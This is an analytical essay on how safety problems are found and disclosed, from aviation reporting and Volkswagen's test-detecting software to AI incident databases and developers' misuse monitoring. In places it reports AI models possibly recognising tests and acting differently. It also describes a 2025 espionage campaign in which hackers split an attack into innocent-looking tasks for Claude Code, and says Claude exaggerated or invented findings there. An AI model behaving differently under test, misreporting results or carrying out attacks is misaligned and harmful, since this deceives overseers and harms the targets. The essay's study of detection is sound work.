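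The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, announced a national reporting programme the following May. According to *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships*, a 2010 study from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, the FAA realised that pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it paid the space agency NASA to collect the reports. NASA had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

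NASA removes the names of people who report and of their airlines, and the FAA waives its penalty for the violation they describe. The waiver applies only if the violation was accidental and not a crime, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found them in violation in the previous five years. A NASA official told the study's author that in 34 years and about 880,000 reports, nobody's identity had leaked.

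Each report goes to an expert, often a former pilot or controller working part-time, who checks whether it describes an immediate danger. If it does, NASA sends out an alert. Analysts then look for other reports of the same event, and at least two of them study the account to establish the cause. They may phone the person who wrote it before they remove identifying details. NASA never recommends a remedy, because it thinks it would lose its reputation for neutrality if it took sides. All this reading is expensive, and funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports climbed. By 2010, NASA could afford to enter only a fifth of them in its public database.

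Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews employees' reports. In the IBM Center study, Mills (2010) counts 45,000 reports to these programmes in 2009 and 48,000 to NASA's programme. The two figures overlap because airlines forward many of their reports to NASA.

Aircraft recorders can help detect problems without anyone having to report them. Airlines with a Flight Operational Quality Assurance programme routinely download the data and search it for events such as an approach that was too fast. Chidester (2007), in *Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process*, audited an attempt to pool flight data and employee reports across airlines. By the spring of 2006, five airlines were adding data from about 50,000 flights a month to one archive, and three airlines were adding between 225 and 250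 employee reports a month to another. The two groups of airlines were partly different, so the figures do not give a number of reports per flight, but the archives were receiving data from far more flights than there were employee reports.

More airlines collect employee reports than flight data. FAA (2022) lists 62 air carriers with an employee reporting programme, about two-thirds of the total, and 33 with a flight-data programme.

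Software that searches flight data finds the events it was programmed to look for. It can show that an aircraft left its assigned altitude, but not whether the crew misheard an instruction or misread a chart. Pilots' reports can supply that kind of explanation. NBAA (2019), the American association for business aviation, describes how pilots reported that the name of a navigation point in Ohio, KLINE, was confusing, which no recorder would have shown. The FAA changed the name.

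The FAA's rules for the employee reporting programmes, *AC 120-66C*, describe the resulting safety data as information "much of which would otherwise be unobtainable". This is the opinion of the agency that promotes the programmes, not a count. Aviation lawyers call a report "sole-source" if it is the only evidence that an event took place, and this status matters legally. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, an airline with other evidence of an event may still discipline the employee, and the programmes exclude crimes, drug and alcohol offences and deliberate falsification altogether. A pilot therefore has most to gain from reporting mistakes that nobody else would have discovered.

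Protection for people who report safety problems can go too far. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked their airline's reporting programme to cover the accident, and it agreed. An FAA inspector complained, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the programme's rules were loose enough to invite abuse (DOT OIG, 2009).

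Companies respond to incentives much as pilots do. In the late 1980s Continental Airlines hired former FAA inspectors to audit its operations and reported the violations they found to the FAA, which fined the airline. Other airlines were reluctant to follow Continental's example, so in 1990 the FAA began offering milder treatment to companies that disclosed accidental violations before the agency learned of them.

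Mills warns that voluntary reporting works only with companies that want to comply. A company that wants to evade the rules can report its minor violations, hoping that officials will not look for the serious ones. The American agency that oversaw offshore drilling relied on such companies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the agency's staff admitted to Congress that they had not inspected the rig's critical safety device and had taken the companies' word that it worked. Mills concludes that voluntary reporting should supplement inspections and penalties but never replace them.

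### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

From 2009, Volkswagen evaded US emissions limits by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The test was easy to recognise because it followed a fixed, published routine on rollers in a laboratory.

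Researchers uncovered this fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, and it assumed that cars built to the stricter American limits would prove it. It paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2013 the engineers put portable measuring equipment in the back of each car and drove around Californian cities, and they took one car to Seattle and back.

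A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty measuring equipment an unlikely explanation and showed that a diesel could comply. But both Volkswagens passed when the team tested them on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator.

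The team published its results in May 2014. It could not say what caused the discrepancy it had found, and it accused no one of cheating. Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical and recalled cars for a software update that December. The Californian regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found they still polluted too much. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess pollution. In August an employee told Californian officials about the cheating software, against his supervisors' instructions, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty. The company formally admitted the deception in September, sixteen months after the team published its results. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

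Outside researchers first detected Volkswagen's excess emissions, but they needed a regulator to complete the investigation. Neither needed the company's permission to start, because anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust, and the law had already set a limit to compare it with.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Flight crews, airlines and regulators all want to hear about hazards early, because a plane crash can kill the crew, ruin the airline's reputation and embarrass the regulator. AI developers also want to hear about misuse and failures early, but they have much less interest in anyone else hearing about them. Aviation-style reporting therefore suits accidents and near misses that nobody intended, but it would not have exposed Volkswagen's deliberate cheating on emissions tests.

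Aviation's main incentive for reporting mistakes also transfers poorly to AI. A pilot who reports a mistake fears losing a government-issued licence, and the government can promise not to take it away. AI engineers have no such licence. They fear their employer, and a regulator's waiver does not protect them from that employer.

AI also has no equivalent yet of NASA's analysts. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, compared reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and argued that AI needs mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, as well as an independent body to investigate serious incidents. Aviation's experience suggests that employing people to read the reports will be the expensive part. Editors of AI incident databases read what people send them, but they cannot demand a company's logs. Some authorities in Europe and California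 now receive reports from AI companies, and having enough staff to study those reports matters as much as requiring companies to send them.

However, independent reviewers could apply the hospital study's method to the logs on AI developers' servers. They could draw a random sample of stored conversations, count the cases of misuse or failure, and check how many the developer's monitoring had flagged, which would give a miss rate. Privacy is a serious obstacle, though the airlines found a partial solution. In the pooled archive that Chidester audited, flight data stayed on each airline's premises, and a central server sent approved queries and received only summary results.

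Such a review would miss harm that happens after the conversation ends, such as a fraud carried out with a letter that looked innocent when the model wrote it. It would miss even more with models that people can download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no logs of that use. These models give someone planning misuse the same advantage that a router without security software gives a spy.

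Outsiders exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions independently, and they can test some AI models the same way. They can question any model on public sale, and they can examine a downloadable model about as freely as the West Virginia engineers examined a Jetta. They have no such access to models that a company uses only internally, and a developer can close a tester's account or change the model overnight. AI models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, even if no engineer programmed them to. The engineers also tested a car on the road to Seattle, and AI testers would be wise to likewise observe models in ordinary use as well as in standard evaluations.

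Researchers who test AI models often lack a legal limit to measure against. The law limits how many grams of nitrogen oxides a car may emit, but few laws limit how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice. California could also threaten to keep Volkswagen's next models off the market, whereas developers can mostly release general-purpose AI models without a regulator's approval. A researcher who finds a discrepancy in an AI model therefore usually has to rely on publicity, a lawsuit or the developer's willingness to investigate.

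## What AI incident records show about who discovers cases

Dyck and colleagues could trace frauds back to a first detector because investors reliably sue after a large fraud, and the lawsuits leave a paper trail. AI cases often leave no such trail. Researchers comparing many AI cases mostly use three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). All three start from material that is already public, so they are better evidence of who tells the public about AI problems than of who notices them.

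### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database depends on people who read about a case and fill in a web form. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, with 4,932 from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors send in stories they come across, though some run keyword searches or translate foreign news. Richards, Benn and Zilka found in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The busiest contributors were current or former editors.

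Because so few people do most of the work, their interests affect what the database contains. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election prompted a closer look at the local press and then a search through older stories. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to the database's growth. An earlier roundup by Atherton counted 108 new entries between November 2025 and January 2026, and the rise to 148 could reflect more harm, but it could also reflect an editor having more time or a new country to search.

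The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository works similarly. Members of the public submit cases, mainly from general and trade news, and editors review them. It also includes controversies where nobody may yet have shown any harm, such as an outcry over a software company's new terms of service.

The OECD uses software instead of volunteers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor takes its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents (in which harm occurred), hazards (in which harm plausibly could have occurred) and unrelated events. The models also classify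 each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received.

Another model uses three of the articles to write the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm. For the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), for example, software wrote the summary of how the agent wiped a rental-management company's data and the explanation of why the event counted as an incident.

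This method produces far more entries. The OECD reported that the monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, while the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November was number 1828. But the monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days. If a newspaper reports a lawsuit over the event six months later, the software will probably treat the lawsuit as a new event.

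### Who told the public about 202 cases

In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) used the AIAAIC repository to count who first revealed each case to the public. They took the entries for 2023 and 2024 that the repository labelled as privacy or ethical issues. Two researchers read every report independently and met weekly to settle disagreements. When several sources revealed a case together, they credited each source, so some of the 202 cases appear in more than one row of the table.

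| Who first told the public | Cases | Share of the 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and other members of the public | 76 | 38% |
| Media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| Developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations using the AI system | 4 | 2% |
| Organisations holding large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
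| White-hat hackers | 2 | 1% |
| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

White-hat hackers are security experts who look for weaknesses before criminals can use them. The organisations with large datasets were mostly affected parties, including social media platforms and forums whose content AI developers had copied without permission. Developers and the organisations using their systems made the remaining ten disclosures.

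The mix of cases explains part of this result. In 78 of the 202, someone had used AI to fake a person's image or voice or to fabricate other content, such as a photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon. Victims and bystanders can see these harms. In many other cases, companies had reused people's data to train or run AI systems. Users may learn of this from a change in the terms of service. Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that problems known only inside a company are scarce in their data, because companies seldom disclose them.

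The sample also depends on how the repository's editors labelled their entries. The researchers checked 20 entries without a privacy or ethics label and found that 12 would have qualified for the study. If that proportion held for all of the roughly 400 such entries, the study left out more qualifying cases than it included. The researchers thought the missed cases resembled the included ones, but 20 entries are too few to be sure.

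More importantly, the table records who disclosed each case, who may not be the person or organization that detected it. A newspaper gets credit for a story even if a victim called the reporter. The Australian Financial Review, for example, might get credit for the Deloitte errors that Rudge had noticed. Regulators often investigate because somebody has complained, so authorities probably detected fewer than 46 of these cases. Victims and researchers must have noticed some of the cases that the table attributes to the media and the authorities.

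Whistleblowers' 1% share is far below the 17% of externally exposed frauds that Dyck and colleagues credited to employees, but the gap is weak evidence that AI workers are more reluctant to speak up. The fraud study counted only wrongdoing by companies, whereas malicious users were at least partly responsible for 51 of the 202 AI cases, and employees are rarely in a position to expose a stranger's deepfake. Organisations' own decisions contributed to 117 cases, but users could see some of those decisions, such as a change in the terms of service, without an insider's help. As in the fraud study, an employee's anonymous tip to a journalist would also count as a media disclosure. With only three whistleblower cases, one or two such misattributions would change the share considerably.

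### How often companies acknowledge incidents

Companies also appear to say little in public about their own AI incidents. Since the beginning of 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have marked the entries for which a developer or deployer published an official response. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then were marked. Responding is easier than disclosing an incident first, because the case is already public and a short acknowledgement is enough.

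*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether publicly traded companies report AI incidents in their required SEC filings. The study merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents and found 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. The companies reported 33 of these incidents (1.7%) in their filings. This figure does not update the 3% in the table above, because a company may have admitted an incident on its blog but thought it too small to mention to investors, and a filing may not be the first public report of an incident. The study also had to leave out companies with no such filings, including OpenAI, which it linked to more incidents than any company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

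Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had at least warned of the right kind of risk in their filings. They had for 67% of system failures, which in this study include attacks on AI systems, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers think companies mention harms that could cost them money. A customer injured by a faulty product can sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when disinformation spreads. The researchers could not observe those costs directly, but they found the same pattern within each of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

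McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the threat of lawsuits also keeps companies from writing incidents down. An opponent in court can demand to see a company's frank account of how its product hurt someone. The threat became more serious in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about two thousand similar suits were pending. Companies do keep complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing anything as a harm.

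McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. That might well make products safer, but outsiders would know no more than they do now. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because officials have collected data on software vulnerabilities for decades and companies tolerate it. A government that collected only these incidents would learn about hacking and other attacks, but much less about chatbots that give dangerous advice.

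Some organisations do disclose their own incidents. On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in the Japanese city of Toyooka hit a stone wall on its first day of service, and the city announced the accident and suspended the service. In another recent entry in the AI Incident Database, Cornell University's medical school, Weill Cornell Medicine, told patients that researchers had used their data without authorisation. Both organisations were using AI to provide a service or do research, and neither had a reputation as an AI developer to protect. A crash with passengers on board is also hard to conceal.

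### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The first four match the stages of detection, attribution, recording and disclosure that the Deloitte review went through. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

The chances of passing each filter multiply, so small differences at each one compound. Suppose one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance. About 26% of cases of the first kind will reach the database, but fewer than 2% of the second. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 17 cases of the first for every case of the second.

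Mengesha and colleagues expect that an event is most likely to enter incident records if it is sudden, strange and obviously AI-related, especially if the victim speaks English and has the means to draw attention to it. A chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral in the United States will almost certainly be recorded. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to pursue it, and the lender may replace the model before anyone has identified the problem.

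Their own case study shows how much a database can differ from what happens in practice. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when people in the United States sought support. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how well its models responded. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of how many people used ChatGPT and its competitors.

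| Conversational AI and self-harm in the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the AI responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |

The OECD entries increased almost tenfold, while the estimated number of bad responses rose by two-thirds. Because total use tripled, the share of conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to a third. Conversations had probably become safer, but someone who watched only the OECD's count would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

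The estimates are rough because they assume that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that those chatbots respond equally well. Most bad responses presumably caused no injury that a database would record, so one would not expect to find four million entries. The estimates were possible only because OpenAI published a count from its own servers, which news stories could not have supplied.

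Databases can also list incidents late. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date under which a database listed it, among incidents where they knew both dates. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was 485 days or more. One entry that the AI Incident Database displayed in November 2026 concerns a Taiwanese gang that used voice-changing software in romance scams. The gang began creating dating profiles in 2022, and prosecutors charged 57 people in September 2026. Any count of last year's incidents will therefore keep rising for some time, and the cases added later may have different discoverers, because prosecutors take years to bring a case while victims of a viral deepfake speak up within days.

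### How publication distorts the picture

An example with invented numbers shows how these filters affect a count of who discovers cases. In it, an AI system is misused 1,000 times in one year. The developer detects 400 of these misuses and publishes 20. People outside the company detect 60 and publish them all. Employees detect another 40 that the company's monitoring missed, and 4 of these become public. The example assumes that no two parties detect the same case.

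| Who detected the misuse | Cases detected | Share of detections | Cases published | Share of the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 400 | 80% | 20 | 24% |
| Outsiders | 60 | 12% | 60 | 71% |
| Employees | 40 | 8% | 4 | 5% |
| Total | 500 | 100% | 84 | 100% |

The developer made 80% of the detections but accounts for 24% of the public record. Outsiders look like the main discoverers because they published everything they found, while the developer published one case in twenty. Each party's share of the public record depends on two numbers multiplied together, the cases it detected and the fraction it published:

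share of public record = (cases detected × fraction published) ÷ all published cases

For the developer, this is 400 × 0.05 ÷ 84, or 24%.

We cannot infer who detects most misuse from the public record without knowing what fraction of detections is published. If the developer had detected only 20 misuses and published every one, the public would see the same 84 cases, but the developer would have made 17% of the detections (20 of 120) instead of 80%. Similarly, Hadan and colleagues attribute 3% of disclosures to developers, but developers could be catching most misuse and disclosing little of it, or catching hardly any.

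A regulator could tell which of the two possibilities is true if the developer reported how many cases it had detected in total. The regulator could then divide the number of published cases by that total to get the share published, and use that share to correct the public record. A developer could inflate the total by counting trivial violations, so the regulator would need to define what counts as a case and inspect a sample.

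Even an honestly reported total would not include the 500 misuses that nobody detected. They are half of all cases in the example, and they appear in neither half of the table.

### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

Capture-recapture is a method of estimating how many cases appear on neither of two lists from how much the lists overlap. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and check what fraction is marked. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of all the fish in the lake.

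For two lists of AI misuses, call the length of the lists n1 and n2, the number of cases on both lists m, and the unknown total N. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should equal the share of all cases that appear on the first:

m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose the lists contain 60 and 50 cases and have 15 in common. Fifteen is 30% of the second list, so the first list's 60 cases should be about 30% of the total, which makes the total about 200. The two lists together contain 95 different cases (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 are on neither.

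This works only if being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Lists built from the same news stories are far from meeting this condition. Suppose there are 200 misuses and journalists cover 75 of them. One database picks 60 of those 75 and the other picks 50, each at random. They will have about 40 cases in common, so the formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. This estimate includes only the misuses in the news and leaves out the 125 that no journalist covered.

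The result is very sensitive to the overlap, as the same two lists show:

| Cases on both lists | Estimated total | What could produce this overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | The lists cover different countries or kinds of misuse |
| 10 | 300 | Researchers fail to match 5 of 15 shared cases |
| 15 | 200 | The lists are independent |
| 40 | 75 | Both lists draw on the same 75 news reports |
| 50 | 60 | One list copies all its cases from the other |

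The existing AI databases are in the lower part of this table. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an extreme case, a tracker that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so every incident on it is also in that database. Anyone who treated the two as separate lists would estimate that the total number of incidents equals the number in the AI Incident Database, and conclude that the database had missed nothing.

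Matching cases is also difficult, because two editors may describe the same event under different names and dates. Hadan and colleagues found in 2024 that the AIAAIC repository already included most of the incidents in the other two databases. Two years later, Allmendinger and colleagues found 6,129 incidents in the OECD monitor that matched nothing in the other two, which together had 2,872. The monitor's rapid growth explains some of the difference, and the matching rules may explain some too. Allmendinger and colleagues set their software to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, since wrongly merging two records would erase an incident, and missing a match would only leave a duplicate. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but in a capture-recapture estimate each missed match reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high.

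Shared sources and poor matching bias the estimate in opposite directions. These errors could cancel out, so a plausible total would not be evidence that either error was small.

A better pair of lists would come from people who find misuse in different ways. For example, a regulator could compare the accounts a developer banned for fraud with the fraud cases in which police found that developer's AI system on a suspect's computer. The lists would still be somewhat dependent, because clumsy criminals are easier for both the developer and the police to catch, and each sometimes alerts the other. Both effects increase the overlap, so the estimate would be too low and the regulator should treat it as a minimum.

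With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of these connections, but not for misuse that is equally well hidden from everyone. The Arthur Andersen estimate of undetected fraud addressed that problem by using an event that suddenly made people scrutinize one group of companies much more closely than the rest. Reviewing a random sample of a developer's logs, as the inspector general did with hospital records, would deliberately create a similar comparison.

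## Monitoring by AI developers

AI companies already search the logs that an independent reviewer would want to sample. They look for customer misuse both during conversations and afterwards, and nobody outside the company can see as much.

### From a flag to a ban

Most of this search is automatic, because people could read only a tiny fraction of the traffic. Classifiers are programs that score text by how likely it is to break a particular rule. They check user messages and model responses, and can block an exchange immediately. Sidhu and colleagues describe two further layers: slower classifiers that examine conversations flagged by the first ones more thoroughly, and periodic searches of stored logs, which can find problems that the instant checks miss.

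Some newer monitors examine a model's internal activity instead of the text. They come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating this activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

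In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, according to Anthropic's September threat report. The proposed project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to study changes that help it spread and escape the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. That combination worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate further, even though the classifier seemed to have stopped every exchange.

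The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform and notified governments and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. The public learned of the case in September, but not the names of the institutions or countries.

The classifier alone would have recorded only a blocked request. People connected that request to a platform, which they could do only because they looked beyond one conversation. Anthropic's fraud investigators found something similar with a network of dating apps. Each chat looked like ordinary role-play with an AI companion, but the network advertised its service as fully human and in two weeks had used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people.

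Linking accounts can also bring harmless activity into an investigation. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In other cases, criminals used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Investigators therefore have to establish who used an account as well as what they did with it.

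### Why most flags are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a hypothetical company screens 10 million accounts a month, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious violence. If its classifier catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will flag 95 accounts correctly and about 50,000 wrongly.

The classifier flags 95 of the 100 dangerous accounts. It also flags 0.5% of the remaining 9,999,900, which is about 50,000. The share of flags that are correct is:

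correct flags ÷ all flags = 95 ÷ (95 + 50,000) = 0.2%

A reviewer would have to read about 527 flagged accounts to find one dangerous user. The same classifier does far better against common kinds of misuse:

| How common the misuse is | Accounts involved | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 49,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
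| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, the flags in the last row would take about 8,350 hours a month to review, or 60 full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, the reviewers would cost about $500,000 a month, or $5,300 for each dangerous account found. They would also read the private conversations of 50,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

Companies can reduce the number of flags people must review by adding a second automatic check. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the correct flags and discards 99% of the false ones. About 86 correct flags and 500 false ones remain, so roughly one in seven is correct. Two reviewers could then spend half an hour on each flag. But the company now misses 14 dangerous users instead of 5, and the improvement will be smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's murder scene.

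Real searches run into the same problem. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search had started with a group chosen for being suspicious.

### What the companies report catching

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine propaganda campaigns.

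| How Anthropic found the campaign | Number | Where the campaigns came from or whom they served |
|---|---|---|
| Internal detections | 2 | A Turkish firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia; Russian state media |
| Internal investigations | 5 | A French advertising agency; Iranian state bodies; an Iranian opposition group; supporters of a Bangladeshi party; officials of the United Arab Emirates |
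| Tips from outside | 2 | A Russian operation in the Central African Republic; a political campaign in Kenya |

The tip about the Central African Republic came from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed that users it had dealt with before were active again. That leaves seven of the nine campaigns attributed to Anthropic's own monitoring, but the table probably overstates how independent that monitoring was. For most of the five campaigns in the middle row, Anthropic does not explain what prompted its investigation. It may have been a news story or a colleague at another company.

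The weapons cases are better evidence that developers can see activity that others cannot. Governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have usually uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, long after the design work was done. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had apparently failed.

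OpenAI also publishes its findings as case studies. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. One cluster produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it needs data centres, so the cases it chooses to publish may not be representative.

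OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. The Russian campaign ran a sham research centre and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees wrote much of the centre's published material without AI. OpenAI could see the planning and the forged documents in its logs, but not the material written without ChatGPT.

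AI companies have an unusually strong incentive to detect distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model, because it threatens their business. Google published a threat tracker on distillation earlier in 2026. In its September report, which mentions the tracker, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million distillation exchanges with Claude between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba.

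None of this shows how much misuse the companies miss. Anthropic does not report the total number of flags, false alarms or outside tips alongside its cases. It separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts, so the figure excludes any misuse they missed. If the number of bans rises next year, either misuse or detection may have increased. Publishing totals for flags, reviews and tips would take the companies little effort, and a reporting duty could require it.

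Anthropic admits to individual failures. In one of a set of Chinese surveillance cases, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again. In another, it helped across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. These admissions are useful to other developers, but they cover only misuse that Anthropic eventually found, so they can't be used to estimate the share of misuse that Anthropic misses.

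### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

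People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did most of the work in between. It mapped a target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results before approving the attack. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

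Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace of requests, which reached several per second, and on how much more data Claude took in than it wrote out for people to read. However, Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

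The hackers had lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but by then they had broken into some of their targets. Monitoring therefore limited the campaign but did not prevent it.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large volume of data. Anthropic published its report in November. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

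The report gives no start date for the campaign, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how long the intruders went unnoticed, whereas Mandiant can calculate the typical time for intrusions into its clients' networks. It also does not indicate whether any victims had noticed the intruders before Anthropic contacted them. If any had, they detected those intrusions before Anthropic did.

Banning the accounts may not have ended the espionage either. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations, and it could see only what happened on Claude. The warning mattered more than the ban to any victim that still had an intruder in its network.

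The account comes from one company, Anthropic, which also sells AI to the defenders it urges to adopt it. But Anthropic had commercial reasons not to publicise that spies had used its product successfully, so its admission that they did is more believable. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

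### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's monitoring found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, but the company did not warn the police. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery to "automated tools and human investigations". OpenAI banned the account and considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The threshold required an imminent and credible risk, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

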